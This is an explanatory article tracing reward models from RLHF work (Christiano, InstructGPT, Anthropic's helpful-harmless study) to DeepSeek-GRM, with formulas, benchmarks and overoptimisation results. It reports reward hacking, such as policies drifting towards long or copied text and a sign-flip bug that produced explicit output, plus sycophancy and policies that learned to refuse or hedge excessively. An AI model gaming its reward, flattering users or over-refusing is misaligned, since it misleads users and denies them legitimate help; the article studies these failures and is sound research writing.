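# Reward models from human feedback to generative judges: the lineage of DeepSeek-GRM

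## What a reward model does

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers, in place of a person or a fixed rule. Developers use reward models mainly in post-training, which takes a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. The scores determine which kinds of answer training makes more common. Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does.

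Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In RLHF, people usually compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a single number. Some later reward models write their judgements in words. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one of these, DeepSeek-GRM, in April 2025. It writes its own criteria before it scores answers.

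### Why the score has to come from a model

A short program can score responses to some tasks, by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. Most requests can't be checked this way. For example, nobody can write a function that scores the quality of a condolence letter. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, traces RLHF to these hard-to-specify problems, since people often cannot put their preferences into words.

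The criteria also change from one request to the next. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that people want concise summaries but do not necessarily want concise creative writing, and that a request for help with a violent crime calls for a flat refusal, while a message about self-harm calls for compassion too. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for some older collections of human preferences at between 60 and 70%, because the people who labelled them disagreed with one another.

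People can fairly easily say which of two answers is better, and RLHF builds on this. Developers gather many preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one) and train a reward model to predict the labels. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, calls this reward model a proxy objective. Training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, in the hope that people would rate them highly too.

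### The training loop

A prompt from the training set goes to the policy, which generates an answer. The reward model takes in the prompt and the answer and returns a score. An optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the policy's internal parameters, then changes them slightly so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The changed policy answers the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches or more. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the update to one line, which for a whole answer reads:

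Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, θ the policy's parameters, and πθ(y | x) the probability that the policy produces y given x. The gradient, ∇θ log πθ(y | x), is the direction to move the parameters to make the answer more likely. Ψ is a number for how good the answer was. The update moves the parameters along the gradient if Ψ is positive and in the opposite direction if Ψ is negative.

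Ψ is usually the advantage, which is how far an answer's score is above or below the policy's average, rather than the raw score. Suppose the policy answers one prompt four times and the reward model returns 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The average is 0.425, so the first and third answers have positive advantages (0.275 and 0.075) and become more likely, while the other two become less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek uses widely, calculates advantages from groups like this one and also divides each difference by the spread of the scores.

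The answer's quality affects this calculation only through the score. If a reward model gives long answers more credit than they deserve, the policy will drift towards long answers. This is reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but the quality it stands for does not. It requires no intention to cheat, because the update strengthens whatever scored well, whether or not the score was deserved.

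The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model. The reference is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Lambert, in *Regularization*, gives the standard form, in which the optimiser works with

r = r_RM − λ · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_RM is the reward model's score, π the policy, π_ref the reference model and λ a weight that the developer sets. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another; it is zero when the two are identical. In practice the training program estimates it from the answers that the policy has just generated. It takes the log-probability that the policy gives to an answer and subtracts the log-probability that the reference gives to the same text. If these are −40 and −50, the difference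 is 10. With λ at 0.02 the penalty is 0.2, and an answer that scored 0.7 counts as 0.5.

The penalty is large where the policy gives substantial probability to text that the reference model would almost never produce, which is also where training tends to fail. Lambert's examples of over-optimised output include repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches wildly wrong answers. But the penalty also applies to real improvements that move the policy away from the reference. If λ is too high, the policy hardly learns, and if it is too low, the policy can more easily exploit the reward model's mistakes. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include a penalty of this type.

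### Choosing the best of several answers

A reward model is also useful outside training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), lists selection among finished answers as a main application, alongside reinforcement learning and filtering training data. In the simplest version, best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. With the four scores above, the user would see the answer that scored 0.7.

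Picking the best of n answers does not change the policy, as Lambert stresses in *Rejection Sampling*. It requires enough computing power to generate n answers instead of one, and Lambert reports that the more expensive tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Rejection sampling begins in the same way but then trains the policy on the selected answers.

Best-of-n has its own form of reward hacking. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, point out that a larger sample is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain one that exploits the reward model. They had reward models choose among 1 to 32 answers and checked whether each choice was correct. A perfect scorer could only gain from having more answers to choose from, but many of the reward models over-optimised on a set of programming problems.

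### Kinds of reward model

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced DeepSeek-GRM, classifies reward models by what they output and by how they score. It distinguishes three types by output. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, usually from a small extra layer on top of a language model. A semi-scalar reward model outputs a written judgement, which the paper calls a critique, and a separate number. A generative reward model (GRM) outputs only text, from which a program extracts the score or verdict.

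Reward models also differ in whether they score answers pointwise or pairwise. A pointwise model gives each answer its own score, while a pairwise model only picks the better of two answers.

This example shows what each combination produces. A user asks whether grapes are a good treat for a dog. Answer A says no, explains that grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs, and suggests a slice of apple instead. Answer B, which is longer and more cheerful, says yes, praises the vitamins, and advises cutting the grapes in half. The outputs below are invented to show the format.

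| Output | Scoring | Method | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Pointwise | Bradley-Terry reward model | A: 2.1. B: −0.4. |
| Scalar | Pairwise | PairRM | 1.3 (above zero, so A wins) |
| Semi-scalar | Pointwise | CLoud | A: "Correct, and names the danger." 1.8. B: "Friendly, but the advice could poison the dog." −2.2. |
| Semi-scalar | Pairwise | LLM-as-a-judge with token probability | "B overlooks a serious risk." Probability of the verdict "A": 0.94. |
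| Generative | Pairwise | LLM-as-a-judge | "B recommends a food that is toxic to dogs. Verdict: A." |
| Generative | Pointwise | Pointwise GRM | "A is accurate and offers a safe treat. B is dangerous. A: 9. B: 2." |

The Bradley-Terry reward model, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons, is the most common type. It learns from preference pairs but, once trained, scores one answer at a time. PairRM, a pairwise model, takes two answers together and returns one number, whose sign shows which is better. CLoud, short for "critique-out-loud", writes a critique first and then bases its score on it.

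LLM-as-a-judge means prompting a general language model to grade or compare answers. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, in which the judge is told to explain its comparison briefly, ignore the order and length of the answers, and end with A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. The token-probability variant uses the same kind of judge but uses the probability of the verdict as a score. DeepSeek-GRM belongs in the last row, and by default gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10.

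These distinctions matter to Liu and colleagues because they settle two practical questions. The first is whether a reward model can judge better by running several times on the same input. A scalar model returns the same number every time, so repetition adds nothing. A generative model can write a different critique on each run, and its scores can be added up. If three runs give answer A 9, 8 and 9, and answer B 2, 4 and 3, the totals are 26 and 9. The totals also cover a wider range than a single score out of ten, which helps separate answers of nearly equal quality. Semi-scalar models fall in between, since their critiques may change a good deal from run to run while their scores barely change.

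Reward models also differ in how many answers they can take as input. A pointwise model can handle any number. A pairwise model has no natural way to rate a single answer, and usually needs an extra procedure for three or more.

The pointwise generative model does best on these two measures, and Liu and colleagues chose that design. But writing a critique takes far longer than computing one number, and they acknowledge that this slowness limits large-scale use in reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to score every answer the policy generates.

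Other researchers classify reward models differently. Zhou and colleagues recognise only two families, generative models and "discriminative" ones, which usually output a number. Lambert counts CLoud as generative, although its final output is a number. The result of a comparison between generative and scalar models therefore depends partly on how its author classifies the models in between.

### How reward models are tested

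The most direct test of a reward model would be to train a policy with it and see how good the policy becomes. Frick and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive, and developers mostly rely on a cheaper measure: how often the reward model picks the answer that the label marks as better. For a model that outputs scores, over N preference pairs,

accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[s(chosenᵢ) > s(rejectedᵢ)]

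where s is the score and the bracket counts as 1 if the chosen answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives 50%. In the dog example every row of the table would count as correct, and a narrow win would count as much as a wide one.

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, tests reward models on 2,985 prompts in four main sections (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). Chat Hard includes trick questions and rejected answers that look good but respond to a slightly different prompt. The best open model in their published ranking scored 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard. Scores rose quickly, so Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

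Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from Frick and colleagues, has two parts. One consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. The other has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that programs have checked for correctness.

RMB, from Zhou and colleagues, covers helpfulness and harmlessness with more than 18,000 pairs across 49 kinds of real-world situation. It also includes a much harder best-of-n test, in which the reward model must place the best answer above every listed loser. OpenAI's GPT-4o, as a judge, reached 81.5% on the helpfulness pairs and 63.9% on the corresponding best-of-n lists.

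The labels in these collections measure different things. A Chatbot Arena vote records one visitor's preference, while a program's check records whether an answer is correct, regardless of how well it is written. RMB's labels come from GPT-4's scores. When Zhou and colleagues had people judge a sample of the pairs, their judgments matched the labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. GPT-4o ranked first overall on RMB, but some of its lead may come from favoring the same kinds of answers as GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

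## Learning a score from human comparisons

Before 2017, most of reinforcement learning's successes were on tasks that already had a clear score, such as video games. For other tasks, somebody has to write a reward function, a formula that turns what the system observes and does into a number. The formula often misses part of what its author wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. It isn't clear how to define success from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often leads to reward hacking.

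People can instead demonstrate the task. In imitation learning the system copies the demonstrations, and in inverse reinforcement learning it infers a reward function that would explain them. But people cannot easily demonstrate how a robot with many joints and a non-human body should move, and a system that only imitates people cannot do much better than they do, as *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out.

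People can also rate the system's behaviour as it practises. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, learned fairly simple tasks from such ratings. If a system needed thousands of hours of practice, someone would have to watch all of it.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample of an agent's behaviour, trained a reward model to predict those judgements, and used it to score the rest. Other researchers had already learned rewards from human rankings, but on small problems, often with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with large neural networks.

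### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, Christiano and colleagues used a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength s, and assumes that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A reward model's score r can be negative, so the strength is e^r, which is always positive. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

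P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

Training looks for the scores that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimises

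loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over all the preference pairs. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, the predicted probability of the person's choice is σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the person had chosen the other answer, the probability would be 0.269 and the loss 1.313. A reward model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of 0.693 either way.

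Each training step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score. The size of the push is one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the human's choice. For the scores above, it is 0.269 if the human preferred the higher-scored answer and 0.731 if the human preferred the other one. Pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently therefore have little effect.

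Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.2. The difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 1.2 alone doesn't show whether an answer is good. The labels also compare answers to the same prompt, so the loss doesn't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. Developers usually pick a zero point after training. Multiplying the scores does change the probability. Doubling them, for example, raises the difference to 2 and the probability to 0.881.

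The model assumes that one number per answer can explain people's choices. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. The model also predicts that people almost never choose the lower-scoring answer when the gap in scores is large, but real labellers sometimes press the wrong key or lose concentration. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

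### Simulated robots and Atari games

In the 2017 experiments, the policy was trained continuously while people compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They could choose either clip, call a tie or say that they couldn't tell. The reward model scored each moment, and a clip's score was the sum of those scores. The system trained several reward models at once and mostly asked people about pairs on which the models' predictions differed. Contractors received brief instructions for each task and took three to five seconds per comparison.

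The researchers hid the true reward from the learning system and used it only to measure the results. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. Each task had only one run with human labels, and an author did the labelling for two of the tasks.

Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning with the same algorithm, because the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while the game's score rewarded only completed passes. In Qbert, the policy never got through the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

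The method also worked where no reward function existed. A simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright using 900 comparisons, which an author made in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. They also tested both kinds of feedback using simulated labellers who knew the true reward. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from exact scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

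When all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies. Continuing to collect labels as the policy changed helped prevent this.

Human judgement was cheap at the scale of an Atari run, which Christiano and colleagues estimated to cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

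### Turning a language model into a reward model

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a list of numbers, 1,280 in this version of GPT-2, that represents the text so far. The final layer converts this list into 50,257 values, one for each token in the vocabulary, which determine how likely each token is to come next.

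To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and put in one with a single output:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

h is the list of 1,280 numbers the model produces from the prompt and the answer, and w is a list of 1,280 new weights. These weights start random, so the first scores are meaningless. Training on the comparisons adjusts both w and the network beneath it. The network already represents much about grammar, topic and tone, so a few thousand comparisons can be enough.

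Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to choose the best of four answers to each prompt, so that they had to read the prompt only once. The Bradley-Terry formula extends directly to this case, with the probability of choosing an answer equal to its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four answers. Ziegler and colleagues then trained the policy against the reward model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI and Anthropic also used in the work described below.

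In two tasks, the policy continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid description. After the policy was trained on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

The method worked less well for summaries. Trained with 60,000 comparisons, the policy became what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier", copying whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% of the time for news.

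The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Some labellers may also have looked for copied text as a quick way of checking accuracy. The reward model learned the labellers' preference for copied text, which was not quite what the researchers wanted.

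A programming error showed how closely the policy followed the labels. It reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured the worst-rated text but still kept it fluent. The researchers had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

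### Summaries with closer supervision

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) put much more effort into the labels than Ziegler and colleagues had. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously during training, which made bad work hard to catch in time. Stiennon's team sent labellers large batches and retrained the models between batches. Labellers went through paid training, wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, and then rated their preference on a nine-point scale. Researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers.

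The result was a public dataset of 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on this feedback beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries did so in 43%. The trained policies also wrote longer summaries, which accounted for some of the gain. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 65% of the time.

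Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model on small edits that labellers made to improve summaries. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. For edits that improved a summary by shortening it, the figures were 62.6% and 76.4%, so the model was more biased towards longer summaries than people were. Optimising harder against an earlier version of the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

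Even so, the reward model predicted labellers' preferences better than ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models. On summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, ROUGE's agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models reached 62%.

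### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. Most of their prompts came from customers who were trying out OpenAI's models. They began with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and trained it in three steps:

1. Labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
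2. Labellers ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. PPO trained the policy against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty.

In the second step, each labeller ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. At first the team shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted, meaning that it memorised its training examples and did worse on new ones. Each answer appeared in up to eight pairs, so a single pass through the data could use it up to eight times. The team stopped the overfitting by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single update. This also took less computation, because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

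Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because it saved computing power and a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable in training. They shifted the reward model's scores so that the labellers' own answers averaged zero.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, though both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3's. The largest model's reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

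Some of InstructGPT's faults may have come from the labels. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect the reward model learned to give hedging higher scores in general.

### Helpful and harmless assistants

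Ouyang and colleagues had put helpfulness first during training, even when a request might be harmful. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Workers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter language model, which offered two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and chose the better reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers then treated as the rejected one.

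The first dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A reward model trained mainly on one goal did much worse than chance on the other, since a refusal is often both the safest and the least useful reply. A reward model trained on a mixture of the two handled both goals.

Early versions of the policies still recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the harmlessness data. Workers always chose the more harmful reply and continued the conversation from it, so the data contained examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. The policies easily learned to refuse, which scored well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this.

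Bai and colleagues also checked whether people's preferences matched the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by the reward model's scores. If one answer scores one point higher than another, a difference of about 174 Elo points, people should prefer it 73% of the time. The predictions were very accurate for reward models trained only on helpfulness, but became less reliable at high scores, where there was little training data.

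The team therefore collected new comparisons from its latest policies and retrained roughly every week, for about five weeks. To test whether this helped, the team trained two policies on equal amounts of data, one with only the original comparisons and the other with a mix of old and new ones. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix.

The reward models were still weak at penalizing fluent mistakes. In one test, on a question about US presidential elections, they strongly preferred a confident explanation with subtle errors to an admission of not knowing the answer. Bai and colleagues had not expected their workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

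### How often people agreed

All these reward models learned from labels on which people often disagreed. The table shows how often two people made the same choice and how often the reward models correctly predicted labellers' choices.

| Work | Task | Two labellers | Labeller and researcher | Two researchers | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Cheerful text, best of four | 38% | 44% | 62% | – |
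| Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries, best of four | 46% | 38% | 61% | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries, pairs | 72% | 77% | 73% | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues | News summaries, pairs | 66.9% | – | – | 66.5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Instructions, pairs | 72.6% | – | – | 72.4% |
| Bai and colleagues | Conversations, pairs | – | 63% | – | 67–74% |

Random choice would give 25% in the first two rows and 50% in the others. Agreement also depends on how similar the answers are. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. Bai and colleagues' reward model was right on 74% of pairs from their first dataset but only 67% of those from their later, better policies.

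Training and discussion can remove some of the disagreement. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another much more often than their labellers did, and Stiennon and colleagues reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed. Bai and colleagues deliberately gave their workers little guidance, and their study had the lowest agreement between workers and researchers among those that used pairs. But more agreement does not always mean better labels. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without their usual screening test, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group did.

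A reward model could predict labels better than one labeller predicts another's, because it can learn the majority view. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, a reward model that always chose the majority's answer would match about 84% of individual labels. If labellers were unanimous on some pairs and guessed on the rest, it would match only about 73%. The reward model's actual accuracy of 72.4% could therefore be close to the limit or well below it.

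Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward models had learned only the preferences of the labellers who trained them. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 69.6%. But all five groups were hired through the same process, so this is little evidence of how well the reward models would predict other people's preferences.

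### Who did the work

A small group of researchers produced most of this work. OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated on the 2017 paper, the next three came from OpenAI, and the last came from Anthropic. Paul Christiano co-wrote the first four. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the first three and the last.

The comparisons came from hired labellers. OpenAI recruited them through the data-labelling company Scale AI, the freelance site Upwork and the labelling service Lionbridge, while Anthropic used Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. InstructGPT used only about 40 contractors, and at one stage about 20 people produced some 80% of Anthropic's data.

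InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model reflects the preferences of these labellers, of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and of OpenAI's early customers, rather than human values in general.

Stiennon and colleagues needed much more labour and computing than the Atari experiments had. The project took thousands of hours of labelling and much of the researchers' own time to maintain its quality. Training their larger policy took about 320 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). Even at OpenAI, they could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries for comparison. Few university groups could have paid for a similar project.

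OpenAI released its summary comparisons and Anthropic its helpfulness data, which allowed others to train reward models without hiring labellers. The first open reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 results on how performance improves with model size, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), still came more than three years later. It lists over 20 implementation details that its authors considered important. By then, Anthropic had reduced its need for labellers by having a language model judge harmlessness, in *Constitutional AI* (2022).

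## Why optimising a learned score goes wrong

Labellers compare only a small sample of answers, usually written by an early version of the policy. A reward model trained on that sample is fairly accurate on similar answers and less accurate on others. Training the policy to score well favours high-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates. As the policy changes, more of its answers are unlike those the labellers saw, and the reward model's errors on them can be much larger.

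Selection causes trouble even when the errors are purely random. Suppose that each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. Among answers with score s, the average true quality is

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error have equal variance, answers that score 2 have an average quality of 1, so half of the apparent gain is error. A higher score still means higher quality on average, so optimising harder does no harm. Quality falls only if the errors behave differently, for example by growing in a direction that the optimiser can follow. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra text has stopped helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats both effects as forms of Goodhart's law,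 the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen summaries get worse under heavy optimisation, but measuring the effect precisely takes more human labels than most projects can afford. In October 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the first systematic measurements. In place of people, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

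They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4. Two curves fitted the gold score R, measured from the original policy's average:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

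The coefficients α and β take different values for the two methods. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how fast further optimisation reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues link α to random error and β mostly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers. Larger proxies had a smaller β, but in reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted proxies of every size.

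The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero, and the gold score peaks, at

d = α / 2β

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak score of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance of the peak, α/2β, as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which means choosing among about 148 answers, and the gain is gone at d = 4, which means choosing among about 24 million. The same calculation for reinforcement learning puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

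Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Results for individual prompts are less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes that had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

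Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and beyond that point more data helped. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Their formula supports the regular retraining that Bai and colleagues used. If the coefficients stay constant, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score.

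Later experiments found the same rise and fall with other models, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. The original work had no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though the logarithm itself fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Their theory implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons should raise the budget by only about 2.3 units.

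### Faults in the labels and faults in the model

In these experiments the gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the only errors came from how the proxies learned from them. Human labels can also differ from what people want, and Gao and colleagues call the absence of this kind of error their main limitation. More labels can help a reward model that has learned the wrong pattern from good labels, but if the labels are biased, training on more of them will make the model learn the bias more accurately.

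Length bias comes largely from the reward model rather than its training data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets in which the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one, yet the models' scores correlated strongly with length.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of score with length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
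|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People | 55.7% | 0.72 | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a question site | 59.6% | 0.55 | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Prompts designed to produce a better and a worse answer | 63.1% | 0.67 | 63% | 64% |

The win rates come from language models that compared each trained policy's answers with its answers before reinforcement learning. The length-only reward, which scored answers by how close they came to a target length, worked about as well as the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the language models may have favoured long answers, but the reward scores also suggest that length mattered. On WebGPT, training increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, 2% of the improvement in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

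The reward models stayed unsure about most of their training pairs. They were confident mainly when the longer answer was preferred, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. Removing pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often had mixed results. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed. On WebGPT, it disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On Stack, the new policy wrote shorter answers than before reinforcement learning, and the language models preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time.

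*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that some preference for length is reasonable, because a longer answer can contain more information. It also warns that suppressing one bias can redirect optimisation towards others. It cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which optimising a policy to exploit length also increased its agreement with the user, and vice versa.

Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, comes at least partly from the labels. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, then measured how well each feature predicted the labellers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, although labellers were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

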